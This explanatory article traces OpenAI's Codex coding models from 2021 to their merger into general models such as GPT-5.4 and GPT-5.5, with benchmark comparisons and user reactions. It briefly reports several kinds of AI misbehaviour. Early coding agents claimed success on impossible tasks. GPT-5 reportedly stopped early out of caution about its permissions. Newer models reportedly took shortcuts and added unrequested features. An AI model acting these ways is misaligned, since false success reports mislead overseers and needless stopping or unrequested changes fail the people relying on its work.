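# GPT-5.5 and the end of OpenAI's separate Codex coding models

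## What are Codex and GPT-5.5?

GPT-5.5 is a large language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text and generates replies to what users write. OpenAI released it on 23 April 2026 in ChatGPT, its chatbot, and Codex, its tool for programmers. A day later, OpenAI made it available through its API, which lets outside developers use the model in their own software. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), the model is strong at writing and debugging code, researching online, analysing data, making documents and spreadsheets, and operating other software.

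Codex is a coding agent. A user describes a change to some software, and Codex reads the files, makes the change and tests it. Until early 2026, OpenAI also trained separate language models for this work, which it also called Codex. GPT-5.5 has no separate Codex version, so programmers who use Codex now get the same general model as everybody else. Judging whether that was a good decision requires knowing which part of the work the model does and which part the program around it does.

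### Three things named Codex

The Codex of 2021 was a model descended from GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model of the time, and its training data included billions of lines of source code as well as ordinary prose (OpenAI, 2021). It turned English instructions into working code, did best in Python, and powered GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. It could take in 14 kilobytes of Python at a time, compared with 4 for GPT-3. OpenAI deprecated it in March 2023, and general-purpose language models replaced it, as The Decoder recalled when the Codex name disappeared from OpenAI's models a second time.

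In April 2025 OpenAI revived the name for a product called Codex CLI (command-line interface). This open-source agent runs on the user's own machine in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. A month later OpenAI released a cloud version, which gives each task its own isolated computer with a copy of the user's code. At launch a task typically took between 1 and 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025). OpenAI later added an extension for code editors and an app. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account of how the agent works, uses "Codex" for the whole family of products.

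The cloud agent launched with its own model, codex-1, a version of the reasoning model o3 that OpenAI had trained further on real programming tasks. It was the first in a line of Codex models that ended with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* describes one of these, GPT-5-Codex, as the successor to codex-1. Each was a variant of a newer general model, so the line did not descend directly from the 2021 Codex.

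The Codex product never depended on the specialized Codex models. Codex CLI ran general models such as o3 and o4-mini for a month before the first Codex model appeared. Users can also connect it to another provider's model if that provider's server accepts requests in the same format. So when OpenAI stopped training Codex models in 2026, the product continued with a different model.

The change took eleven weeks:

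- On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the last full Codex model. It ran everywhere the product did: OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) lists the app, the command line, the editor extension and the web.
- On 5 March came GPT-5.4, a main model, meaning one that OpenAI trained for general use. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*, reported that it brought together abilities that OpenAI had spread across separate models.
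- On 23 April came GPT-5.5, again a main model, with no Codex version beside it.

Newer OpenAI models have since replaced GPT-5.5. By November 2026, OpenAI was directing developers to GPT-6.2 Astra for most work that requires reasoning.

### How a coding agent fixes a bug

A language model by itself only generates text. The program around it, which engineers call the harness, opens files and runs tests.

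For example, one bug report that OpenAI published at the launch of codex-1 concerns astropy, a Python library for astronomers. The library lets users combine small mathematical functions into a bigger one, and a tool called `separability_matrix` shows which outputs depend on which inputs. When a user placed two straight-line functions side by side, the tool correctly showed that each output depended only on its own input. But when the user nested that pair inside a larger combination, the tool wrongly showed that each line's output depended on both inputs. The model's task was to fix the bug by editing and testing the code.

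By Bolin's account of the loop, a run on this request would go roughly like this:

1. The harness puts together a prompt. It contains standing instructions for the model, a list of the tools on offer (one of them runs shell commands, another searches the web), a note on which folders the model may write to and when it must ask permission, the name of the current folder, and finally the bug report.
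2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. What comes back is either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something. Here the first tool call might be a command that prints the file in which `separability_matrix` lives.
3. The harness runs the command. It adds the tool call and the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole thing to the model again.
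4. The prompt now includes the faulty code. The next tool call might run the example from the bug report, to confirm that the wrong answer appears. Suppose the culprit is a line that marks every cell belonging to the inner pair as "True", where it should copy the pair's own matrix. The model's next tool call edits that line.
5. Another tool call runs the library's tests. If one fails, the error message goes into the prompt like any other output, and the model generates another edit.
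6. Once the tests pass, the model generates an ordinary message such as "I fixed the nested case" and no tool call. The harness takes this as the end of the turn and hands control back to the user.

Programmers call this agentic coding. The basic loop doesn't check that the tests passed. The harness stops when the model stops calling tools, whether the model has solved the problem, stopped early or never run the tests. A model's tendency to keep working until the problem is solved therefore has to come largely from training. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train both codex-1 and GPT-5-Codex to run tests repeatedly until the tests passed. In 2025, OpenAI also advised users to review all code from the agent by hand before using it.

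A model's coding score also depends on its harness, and the same model may do better or worse in a different one. Codex CLI comes with written instructions specific to each model, and OpenAI's engineers adapted the harness to GPT-5.3-Codex when they released that model.

### Tokens and the context window

Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, each of which is a short word or a piece of a longer one. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is that a token is about four characters and 100 tokens make about 75 words.

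A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one request, counting both input and output. GPT-5.5 has a window of 400,000 tokens (roughly 300,000 English words) in Codex and 1 million tokens (roughly 750,000 words) in the API. By the same conversion, the window in Codex holds about a hundred times as much as the 2021 model's 14 kilobytes, though the conversion is less accurate for code than for prose.

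A long job can still fill the context window. The harness sends the entire history with every request, so each file the model opens and each test log stays in the prompt. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth request carries 100,000 tokens, and the hundred requests together carry 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 million. Bolin acknowledges that the amount of data Codex sends grows with the square of the conversation's length. Prompt caching reduces the computation: OpenAI's servers keep the work they have already done on the earlier part of the prompt and reuse it, so the computation needed to run the model grows roughly in proportion to the conversation's length instead. Caching works only if the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. If the user moves to another folder halfway through, Codex therefore adds a message about it at the end and leaves the earlier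 text unchanged.

Caching saves computation but doesn't free any space, so Codex also uses compaction, which replaces the history with a much shorter substitute once the token count passes a set threshold. In the astropy example, the substitute would need to preserve the cause of the bug and the edits so far, but could drop the full text of files that turned out to be irrelevant. In an early version, the user had to type a command to start compaction, and the model then wrote a plain summary of the conversation. Codex now compacts automatically, and part of the result is an encrypted item that OpenAI tells developers is not meant for people to read. Users therefore have no direct way to check what Codex has kept or lost during a long run.

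Compaction allows a run to outlast the context window. OpenAI had GPT-5.3-Codex build two video games over millions of tokens, with only stock follow-up prompts such as "fix the bug", and partly credited compaction for the result.

### Reasoning effort

GPT-5.5 is a reasoning model. Before it answers or calls a tool, it can generate working text that the user does not see. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much, with levels of none, low, medium, high and xhigh. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives an example in which 1,024 of a reply's 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, leaving 162 for the answer. Hard problems can take tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. OpenAI charges for these tokens at the output rate, and they take up space in the context window.

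In the API, GPT-5.5's reasoning effort defaults to medium, and OpenAI advises developers to use xhigh only where their own tests show a benefit that justifies the extra time and cost. But OpenAI ran its published tests of GPT-5.5 at xhigh, the slowest and most expensive setting, so a developer who keeps the default may well see lower scores.

### Command line and computer use

All the work in the astropy example went through the command line. The model generated a line of text, and the harness ran it and returned the result as text. A lot of software can't be operated this way. Booking sites and old accounting programs, for example, are designed for a person using a mouse.

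Computer use is the ability to operate software of that kind through its screen. It follows the same loop, but here the harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model returns actions such as clicking at a certain point, scrolling, dragging or typing. The harness, which OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes as "the hands on the keyboard and mouse", carries out the actions and sends a new screenshot. The loop ends when the model returns no more actions.

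Working through the screen is harder than using the command line for the same task. Running a set of tests from the command line takes one short instruction, and the output shows which test failed. Through the screen, the model has to find the right button in a screenshot, give its position accurately enough to click it, and then read the result from another screenshot. Because the sharpness of the screenshot matters, OpenAI recommends sending it at full resolution.

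A model can also combine the two ways of working by writing a short script that drives a web browser, looking at a screenshot to see what happened, and then correcting the script. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 to work this way as well as by clicking, and introduced it as its first general-purpose model with computer use built in. Before that, developers could use a separate preview model made for operating a screen.

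### Percentages and percentage points

Most of the evidence about GPT-5.5 comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. A model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it completes, so the difference between two scores is easy to misstate.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of multi-step jobs on the command line, OpenAI reports 75.1% for GPT-5.4 and 82.7% for GPT-5.5. That is a gain of 7.6 percentage points, or about 10% of the old score. Failures fell from 24.9% of the tasks to 17.3%, a drop of about 31%. These figures are all correct, but they sound very different. The gap in percentage points is the plainest because it translates directly into tasks. Out of every hundred, GPT-5.5 completed seven or eight more than GPT-5.4.

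## What did OpenAI's separate coding models add?

In 2021, a model needed specialised training to be able to program. By December 2025, the general models had caught up, and specialised training added less than two percentage points on the tests for which OpenAI published scores for both kinds of model. OpenAI had also begun using the Codex models to provide code and a coding agent that programmers would want to work with, a quality those tests barely measure.

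### The 2021 model and its shutdown

OpenAI made the first Codex by fine-tuning GPT models, or training them further, on 159 gigabytes of Python from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 problems that they wrote by hand because solutions to existing problems were already on GitHub. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and a program checks it with an average of 7.7 tests. With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8% and GPT-3 solved none.

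GPT-J, another general model, scored about 11%. Code from GitHub made up 8% of its training data, so a general model could learn some coding if its ordinary training included enough code. Specialising was still far more efficient, since a Codex model one-twentieth the size of GPT-J scored about the same.

Chen and colleagues also measured what happens when a model gets many tries. They generated 200 answers to each problem, counted the number that passed (call it c), and calculated the chance that a random pick of k answers would include at least one that worked:

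1 − C(200 − c, k) / C(200, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 2 of the 200 answers pass, a single random pick succeeds 1% of the time, but a random pick of 100 includes at least one passing answer about 75% of the time. A version of Codex with extra training on correct functions scored 37.7% with one try and 77.5% with a hundred. The higher score depends on knowing which answer works. When the researchers used the model's own probabilities to choose one of the hundred, without running the tests, the score was 44.5%. Most of the benefit of repeated attempts came from testing them, and OpenAI later trained its coding agents to run tests themselves.

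OpenAI closed the Codex API in March 2023. In an email to customers, it cited the progress of the general GPT-3.5 models at coding and recommended GPT-3.5 Turbo instead. The email, which a user posted in the thread *Who is still using Codex?* on OpenAI's developer forum, included no test scores. Some developers in the thread disagreed. One pointed out that the largest Codex model accepted about 8,000 tokens, while the replacement accepted 4,096. Another had tried the general models in a product and found that they didn't work for it.

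The short notice annoyed people more than OpenAI's reasoning did. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, wrote that OpenAI gave three days' notice, and called the decision "a major strategic misstep" because it shook developers' confidence in the company just as competition was growing. Scientists would also no longer be able to reproduce research that used the model, since nobody outside OpenAI could download it. After the complaints, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to keep the model available to researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023).

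### What codex-1 learned from practice

The 2021 model learned by predicting the next piece of code in programs people had written. Codex-1, which OpenAI built on o3 in May 2025, also learned from its own attempts at coding tasks, through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes training on real coding tasks in a variety of environments. The training aimed to make the model test its code repeatedly, write code that looks like a human programmer's, and follow instructions exactly. OpenAI described the training of GPT-5-Codex in almost the same words four months later.

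Style matters because colleagues usually review a programmer's change, submitted as a pull request, before it goes into the shared code. A change can pass every test and still be tedious to review. OpenAI reported that codex-1 wrote cleaner changes than o3, and showed both models' fixes for the astropy bug as an example. It did not report how often reviewers preferred codex-1's changes.

Exact instruction following was also useful for projects with a file named AGENTS.md, in which programmers can explain their conventions and list the checks to run. Codex-1's standing instructions required it to follow the AGENTS.md that covered any file it edited, and to run every check listed there, even after editing documentation. If two such files conflicted, the one in the more deeply nested folder took precedence, and a direct request from the user overrode both.

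The clearest measured change was in honesty. In early tests, the agent often reported success on impossible jobs, such as modifying code that didn't exist. OpenAI therefore built training tasks with important files missing or the wrong project loaded. It penalised reports that didn't match what the model had done and rewarded the model for acknowledging what was missing. On artificial tasks of this kind, the agent correctly said it couldn't finish 85% of the time, up from 15%. The test tasks resembled the training tasks, so the improvement on ordinary work may have been smaller.

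The training did not make codex-1 a much better programmer than o3. OpenAI wrote that the extra data improved style and safety "without substantially changing its frontier capability profile", and pointed to the two models' similar scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs.

### How GPT-5-Codex varied its thinking time

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Codex ran on that general model for about a month, as VentureBeat reported. On 15 September OpenAI made GPT-5-Codex the default for cloud tasks in its place. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), the new model was trained on tasks that included building whole projects, debugging, reviewing other people's code and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

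GPT-5-Codex's main selling point was that it could change how long it worked on a problem after starting. ChatGPT used a router, a component that sends each question to a faster or slower model, so it had to estimate the difficulty before any work began. GPT-5-Codex had no router. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI upgrades Codex with a new version of GPT 5* (2025) reports that Alexander Embiricos, who led the Codex product, said the model could get five minutes into a problem and then extend the work by another hour. This suits programming, where a bug that looks like a one-line fix can turn out to involve twenty files.

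OpenAI measured the effect on its own employees' requests, sorting them by the number of tokens the model generated. In the lightest tenth, GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5. In the heaviest tenth, it spent twice as long reasoning, editing and testing. These figures show that GPT-5-Codex varied its effort much more than GPT-5 did. They are weaker evidence that it varied its effort correctly, because OpenAI sorted the requests by length and not by difficulty, so a hard problem on which the model stopped early would also fall in the lightest tenth.

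OpenAI saw the model work alone for more than seven hours on large jobs. Every's *Vibe Check* (2025), an outside review from launch day, reported 35 minutes of continuous coding "if you ask nicely".

The gain in quality depends a lot on the test. On OpenAI's own refactoring test, GPT-5-Codex scored 51.3%, compared with 33.9% for GPT-5. Willison (2025), in *GPT‑5-Codex and upgrades to Codex*, cautioned that the result is hard to judge without the details of the test, though it does show what OpenAI had been working on.

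The new model looks much less impressive on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 bug fixes in Python. The technology site TechRadar reported that it scored 74.5%, while OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) had given 74.9% for GPT-5, the general model. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI had tested GPT-5 on only 477 of the tasks; the other 23 wouldn't run on its systems. On the full set, GPT-5 would have scored about 71.5% if it had failed all 23 and about 76% if it had solved them all, so the new model was somewhere between three points ahead and one and a half behind.

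One benefit of GPT-5-Codex was that users could write shorter prompts. OpenAI told them they could skip long instructions about style and clean code, and Willison noticed that Codex CLI's own standing instructions were notably shorter for GPT-5-Codex than for other models. Training had apparently made some of these instructions unnecessary. But OpenAI recommended the model only for agentic coding, so users who wanted help with anything else had to switch models.

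### Specialists for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2

Flexible thinking time was exclusive to GPT-5-Codex for only two months. On 13 November 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) presented a general model that also adjusted its thinking time to the task. OpenAI still released full-sized and mini Codex versions alongside it, which *Announcing GPT-5.1 in the API* recommended for longer agentic jobs.

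OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max six days later. It was the first model OpenAI trained to keep working by compacting its context when the window filled up, and OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) reports runs of more than 24 hours. It was also OpenAI's first model trained for Windows. At medium effort, it beat GPT-5.1-Codex on SWE-bench Verified with 30% fewer thinking tokens.

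Its headline scores are harder to interpret. It scored 58.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, against 52.8% for GPT-5.1-Codex, but OpenAI ran the newer model at xhigh effort and the older one at high. The model was also less specialized than its name suggests. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025) says OpenAI had trained the underlying model on subjects including software, mathematics, research, medicine and computer use.

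Within a month, the general-purpose GPT-5.2 had outscored Codex-Max on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 62.2%. OpenAI then made a coding version of GPT-5.2 too. On 18 December, in *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025), it promised better work over long sessions, more reliable refactoring and migration of large projects, better performance on Windows and stronger cybersecurity skills.

This pair offers the best measure of what specialising gained, because OpenAI later published both models' scores at the same xhigh effort, next to those of GPT-5.3-Codex:

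| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Difference (points) | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing issues in real projects) | 55.6% | 56.4% | +0.8 | 56.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line jobs) | 62.2% | 64.0% | +1.8 | 77.3% |
| SWE-Lancer IC Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 74.6% | 76.0% | +1.4 | 81.4% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop computer) | 37.9% | 38.2% | +0.3 | 64.7% |
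| Capture-the-flag (hacking challenges) | 67.7% | 67.4% | −0.3 | 77.6% |

The specialist model completed at most two more tasks in every hundred. OpenAI gave no margins of error, so chance could account for some of these differences. On the hacking challenges, the specialist model scored slightly lower, although OpenAI had introduced it as stronger in cybersecurity than any model it had previously released.

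A new generation of the general model raised scores much more than a separate coding model did. On SWE-Bench Pro, according to figures that The Decoder reproduced, GPT-5.1 scored 50.8% and GPT-5.2 scored 55.6%. That gain of 4.8 points is six times the 0.8 that GPT-5.2-Codex then added. A developer who used an up-to-date general model gave up very little on these tests.

A reasonable defence of the specialist is that the tests missed what it was for. SWE-Bench Pro measures whether a change solves the problem, which a clumsy change can do as well as a neat one. None of the five tests separately measures large refactorings or work on Windows. OpenAI did have evidence about the quality of GPT-5-Codex's work, because experienced engineers had found its code-review comments less likely to be wrong or trivial. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it mostly described the improvements in words. The specialist may well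 have been nicer to work with, but the case for keeping a separate model would have been stronger if OpenAI had measured that.

### GPT-5.3-Codex moves beyond code

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and said it combined the coding ability of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. The model also ran 25% faster for Codex users. The previous November, OpenAI had told people to use the Codex models only for agentic coding, but it also advertised GPT-5.3-Codex for slide decks, spreadsheets and user research.

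The last full Codex model improved most at using a computer. Compared with GPT-5.2-Codex, it gained 26.5 points on OSWorld-Verified, which tests office tasks on a desktop. People score about 72% on that test. The model gained 13.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and only 0.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, the test closest to a programmer's ordinary work.

The coding model GPT-5.3-Codex matched the general model GPT-5.2 on GDPval, an OpenAI test of well-specified work tasks from 44 occupations. Both produced work that won or tied in 70.9% of comparisons, though GPT-5.3-Codex ran at a higher effort setting (xhigh rather than high). OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex a step toward "a single, general-purpose agent".

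OpenAI's staff were already using it that way. They had early versions debug the model's own training run and diagnose test results. In one case, to answer a researcher's question about how much more work it did per turn, the model wrote simple programs to estimate how often users were pleased, annoyed or asked to clarify something. It then ran them over all the session logs and produced a report.

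### Codex-Spark, a specialist in speed

A week later OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex for programmers who want to see changes appear as they ask for them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) reports an output of more than 1,000 tokens a second on special chips made by Cerebras. The model handled only text, had a context window of 128,000 tokens and was available as a preview to Pro subscribers.

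OpenAI estimated how long a task takes by adding the time spent reading the prompt, generating the output, running tools, and sending data over the network. A faster model shortens only the first two. At 1,000 tokens a second, a 2,000-token edit takes two seconds to generate, but a three-minute test run still takes three minutes. Spark therefore made small edits and ran no tests unless the user asked, the opposite of how OpenAI had trained codex-1 to work. OpenAI also reworked the connection between Codex and its servers, which cut the overhead of each round trip by 80%, and planned to extend that improvement to all its models.

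In May 2025 OpenAI had already released a small version of codex-1, built on o4-mini, for quick questions and edits on the command line. A bigger general model could not easily match Spark's speed, which came from its small size and its hardware as well as its training.

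## When did the separate line end, and what was merged?

OpenAI stopped making separate Codex models when it released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026. It confirmed this about seven weeks later, just after releasing GPT-5.5, so people sometimes name GPT-5.5 as the model that absorbed Codex. The mix-up matters because GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are both merged models, so comparing them can't show the effect of merging.

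### Huet's statement

Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer experience, wrote on X that OpenAI had unified Codex and the main model since GPT-5.4, "so there's no separate coding line anymore", and that GPT-5.5 took this further. Willison (2026) quoted the post on 25 April as confirmation that no GPT-5.5-Codex would follow.

The Decoder reported in its headline that OpenAI had folded Codex into GPT-5.5, but dated the merger to GPT-5.4 in the article. The mistake was easy to make because GPT-5-Codex had come out about a month after GPT-5 in 2025, so an outsider in March 2026 could still expect a GPT-5.4-Codex. Huet's post made clear that OpenAI had left that model out as a matter of policy.

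The step from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.4 is a better measure of the merger. Between those two models, the scores OpenAI reported rose by 0.9 points on SWE-Bench Pro and fell by 2.2 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

OpenAI gave little public warning. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, was still promoting the specialized coding model in February, weeks before the general model took over its role. In an interview published as Every's *Transcript*, he said that OpenAI was "pushing the frontier on professional software development" and that its Codex model beat every other model on the top coding benchmarks.

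### Why GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.2

In early March, ChatGPT's main reasoning model was GPT-5.2 Thinking, while OpenAI's coding line had reached 5.3. OpenAI had also just released GPT-5.3 Instant, the fast default model for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. But there was never a GPT-5.3 Thinking, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use*.

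OpenAI explained the skipped number in its GPT-5.4 announcement. GPT-5.4 was the first main reasoning model with the coding ability of GPT-5.3-Codex, and its number was meant to reflect that jump and to "simplify the choice between models when using Codex". If OpenAI had called the new model GPT-5.3, programmers would have seen both GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.3-Codex in the menu and could reasonably have picked the older one for coding. OpenAI did not say why it had skipped a Thinking model at 5.3.

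The broader reason was that long jobs usually need several skills. OpenAI argued that combining coding with office work and computer use matters most when a model has to use tools and work for a long time with little help. In one demonstration, GPT-5.4 made a browser game about building a theme park from a single prompt, writing the code and making the artwork with an image tool. It then did the playtesting that a model limited to writing code would have left to the user. It opened the game in a browser, played several rounds, and checked that guests followed the paths and that figures such as money and cleanliness rose and fell when they should.

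Codex already outlined its approach when it started a task, and with GPT-5.4 OpenAI also brought this to ChatGPT for long or complex questions. Users can change the plan while the model is still working.

OpenAI also estimated that GPT-5.4 would finish coding tasks sooner than GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of reasoning effort. The estimate came from a simulation that accounted for both tokens and the time tools take to run, and OpenAI warned that real times could differ substantially.

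### What OpenAI has not disclosed about the training

OpenAI has published almost nothing about how it combined the two lines. Its announcement says that GPT-5.4 "incorporates" the coding capabilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, which could describe very different procedures. OpenAI may have given the main model the same coding tasks and rewards it had used for the Codex models. It may also have used distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, in this case successful runs by GPT-5.3-Codex. With distillation, GPT-5.4 could also have picked up some of GPT-5.3-Codex's habits, good and bad.

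OpenAI also has not said what share of the training went to code, or whether training on code made the model better at anything else. The second omission is more serious, because a large part of the case for a single model is that skills carry over.

The silence is normal for the industry. Dan Shipper, chief executive of the technology publication Every, interviewed six people behind Codex for *How Codex Happened*, a history published in October 2026. According to a Chinese summary of it, 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), Sottiaux was as guarded about training techniques as his counterparts at other labs.

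Sottiaux was more open about how the separate line had started. In December 2024 his team began building a coding agent to speed up OpenAI's own research, and trained it on the company's internal code. Researchers used the agent every day, so the people training it heard about its faults quickly. When Shipper asked how OpenAI had decided to split off a line of models, Sottiaux said there had been no such decision. If that's right, the merger in March didn't reverse a deliberate strategy. The product line grew out of a useful side project, and OpenAI ended it once the main model could do the same work.

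### Was GPT-5.5 a new base model?

Companies train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. The result is called a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into one that answers questions or works as an agent. Because pretraining is expensive, a company may build several releases on the same base model.

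The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* describes GPT-5.5 as the first model since GPT-4.5 whose base OpenAI trained from scratch. The claim appears in both the headline and the article, without a source. If it is correct, every model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 reused or extended an older base.

OpenAI has not confirmed that GPT-5.5 uses a new base model. In its launch post, OpenAI called GPT-5.5 "a new class of intelligence" but did not mention a new base or new pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, used the same phrase with reporters and described the model as a faster and sharper thinker that needs fewer tokens, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). Both descriptions would fit either a new base or a lot of extra post-training on the old one.

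The launch post contains two clues that GPT-5.5 has a new base. OpenAI wrote that larger models are often slower to run, but that GPT-5.5 was as fast per token as GPT-5.4, which suggests that GPT-5.5 is the larger of the two. A larger model would probably need a new base. OpenAI also wrote that it had designed GPT-5.5 together with the Nvidia systems on which it trained and now runs the model. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI gave no size for either model, and a remark about speed is weak evidence.

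If The Next Web is right, GPT-5.5 differs from GPT-5.3-Codex, the last specialized coding model, in both its base model and its merged training, so nobody can attribute its gains over that model to the merger alone. Isolating the merger's effect would require comparing GPT-5.5 with a Codex version built on the same base, like the pair of GPT-5.2 models from December 2025, but OpenAI never released a GPT-5.5-Codex.

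### The case for one model

Programming draws on a lot of knowledge that has nothing to do with code. To fix an error in a payroll program, a model may need to understand tax rules, read a screenshot from an accountant and work out what a vague complaint means. A stronger general model should be better at all of this.

The skills of a coding agent are useful outside coding too. *GPT-5.6全量放送，Codex正式并入ChatGPT*, from the Chinese business publication 钛媒体, argues that the most valuable part of Codex was its ability to accept a task, read the background, use tools, work through the steps and deliver a result. OpenAI later offered this ability to office workers in ChatGPT Work, which is a good reason to think the skills transfer, though it doesn't measure how much.

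One model is also simpler to run. Each extra model needs its own servers, safety tests and instructions in the Codex harness. When OpenAI removed older models from Codex subscriptions in June 2026, a user on its developer forum quoted the company's reason as "fleet simplification". The user found this unconvincing because OpenAI still had to keep the same models running for API customers.

The test scores favour a single model as well, since GPT-5.2-Codex had barely beaten GPT-5.2.

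### The case for specialists

The strongest defence of the specialised coding model came from users who had just lost access to it. In *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user said their subscription allowance lasted all day with GPT-5.3-Codex but less than two hours with the newer models. Another had used GPT-5.3-Codex as a cheap model for basic patches. Several said it wrote better code than GPT-5.5.

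These complaints come from people who were angry enough to post, so they can't show how most programmers felt. One of the more careful users didn't believe the new models were worse, but found that he or she had to write very different prompts to get similar results. Another user advised trying the new models at a lower reasoning effort, which would use fewer tokens.

OpenAI has since weakened the argument about cost by selling general models in several sizes. GPT-5.6, which became widely available in July, came in three sizes. The smallest, Luna, cost a fifth as much per token as the largest, Sol, and at the end of July OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, according to OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026). If Luna is good enough at small patches, somebody who wants a cheap model for that work no longer needs a specialized coding model.

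Speed was another advantage, as OpenAI had shown with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, but general models have closed much of that gap. 钛媒体 reported a top speed of 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate a 2,000-token edit takes just under three seconds, compared with two for Spark. In the autumn OpenAI added an "Ultrafast" mode for the newer GPT-6.1 Sol. It reaches 300 tokens a second in Codex, up to eight times the standard speed, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI开发者工具升级* (2026). The same edit takes about seven seconds in that mode and almost a minute at the standard speed.

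The freedom to tune a model for one group of users is harder to replace. When Shipper tried GPT-5 in Codex before its release in 2025, it was fast and clever but kept stopping too early, seemingly to avoid exceeding its permissions. By then Shipper's company was leaving a rival agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, to build whole features unattended. OpenAI's Codex team was well placed to fix this kind of problem because its product managers and researchers worked together. According to 机器之心, a product manager would say they wished the model could do something, and the researchers would make it happen.

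With a single model, OpenAI has to balance programmers' wishes against everybody else's. The user who started the forum thread reported that the Codex models followed written specifications exactly, whereas GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 tried to be clever, added things and took shortcuts. The same user accepted that people who start without a specification might welcome this. Someone who types "make me a booking page" wants the model to fill in the gaps, while someone with ten pages of requirements wants it to add nothing to them. A setting or a better prompt might satisfy both, but two separately trained models would do it more directly.

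OpenAI later offered versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity work, so it hasn't abandoned specialised models altogether. For programming, a single model seems better for most people, because the specialised coding model added so little on the tests. Programmers with detailed specifications have the most reason to complain, and OpenAI has published nothing that measures what they lost.

### What happened to GPT-5.3-Codex

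GPT-5.3-Codex disappeared from Codex at the start of June 2026 for people who sign in with a ChatGPT account. Users in the forum thread said they had no warning and that OpenAI's page still listed the model as part of their subscription. One reply agreed that OpenAI should have explained the change better and allowed more time before making it. Developers made a similar complaint in 2023, when OpenAI closed the first Codex API with three days' notice.

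People who paid through the API could keep using the model in Codex, but they had to log out of the editor extension or command-line tool and log back in with an API key.

GitHub expanded its use of GPT-5.3-Codex after the release of GPT-5.5. It had added the specialist coding model to Copilot in February. *The Codex Model Sunset* (Vaughan, 2026) records that the model became the default base model for Copilot's business and enterprise customers on 17 May, more than three weeks after GPT-5.5 came out. GitHub promised to support it until 4 February 2027.

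GitHub also advised users of two retiring models to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.2-Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex. At least one large OpenAI customer still saw a place for a coding model after the merger.

Vaughan's timeline gave 23 July as the API shutdown date for the older Codex models. OpenAI deprecated GPT-5.3-Codex, the last Codex model, on 1 October 2026 and will shut it down on 1 April 2027. That is the six months' notice OpenAI's policy guarantees for general models, although the policy guarantees only three months for specialised versions, including Codex models. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Sol, a general model, as the replacement.

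Huet's statement has held so far. OpenAI's newer models for programmers do not carry the Codex name. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, recommends GPT-6 Astra for the most demanding coding, reasoning and professional work. On 29 September, OpenAI released the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in Codex, ChatGPT Work and the API.

### Codex moves into ChatGPT

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI also combined the Codex app with a new ChatGPT desktop app. According to 钛媒体, the new app had three parts: Chat for conversation, Work for general office tasks and Codex for programming. Codex kept its tools for handling repositories and reviewing changes.

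In one sense Codex took over ChatGPT. On a Mac, the ChatGPT app is still identified to the operating system as "com.openai.codex", according to Shipper's history, as reported by 机器之心.

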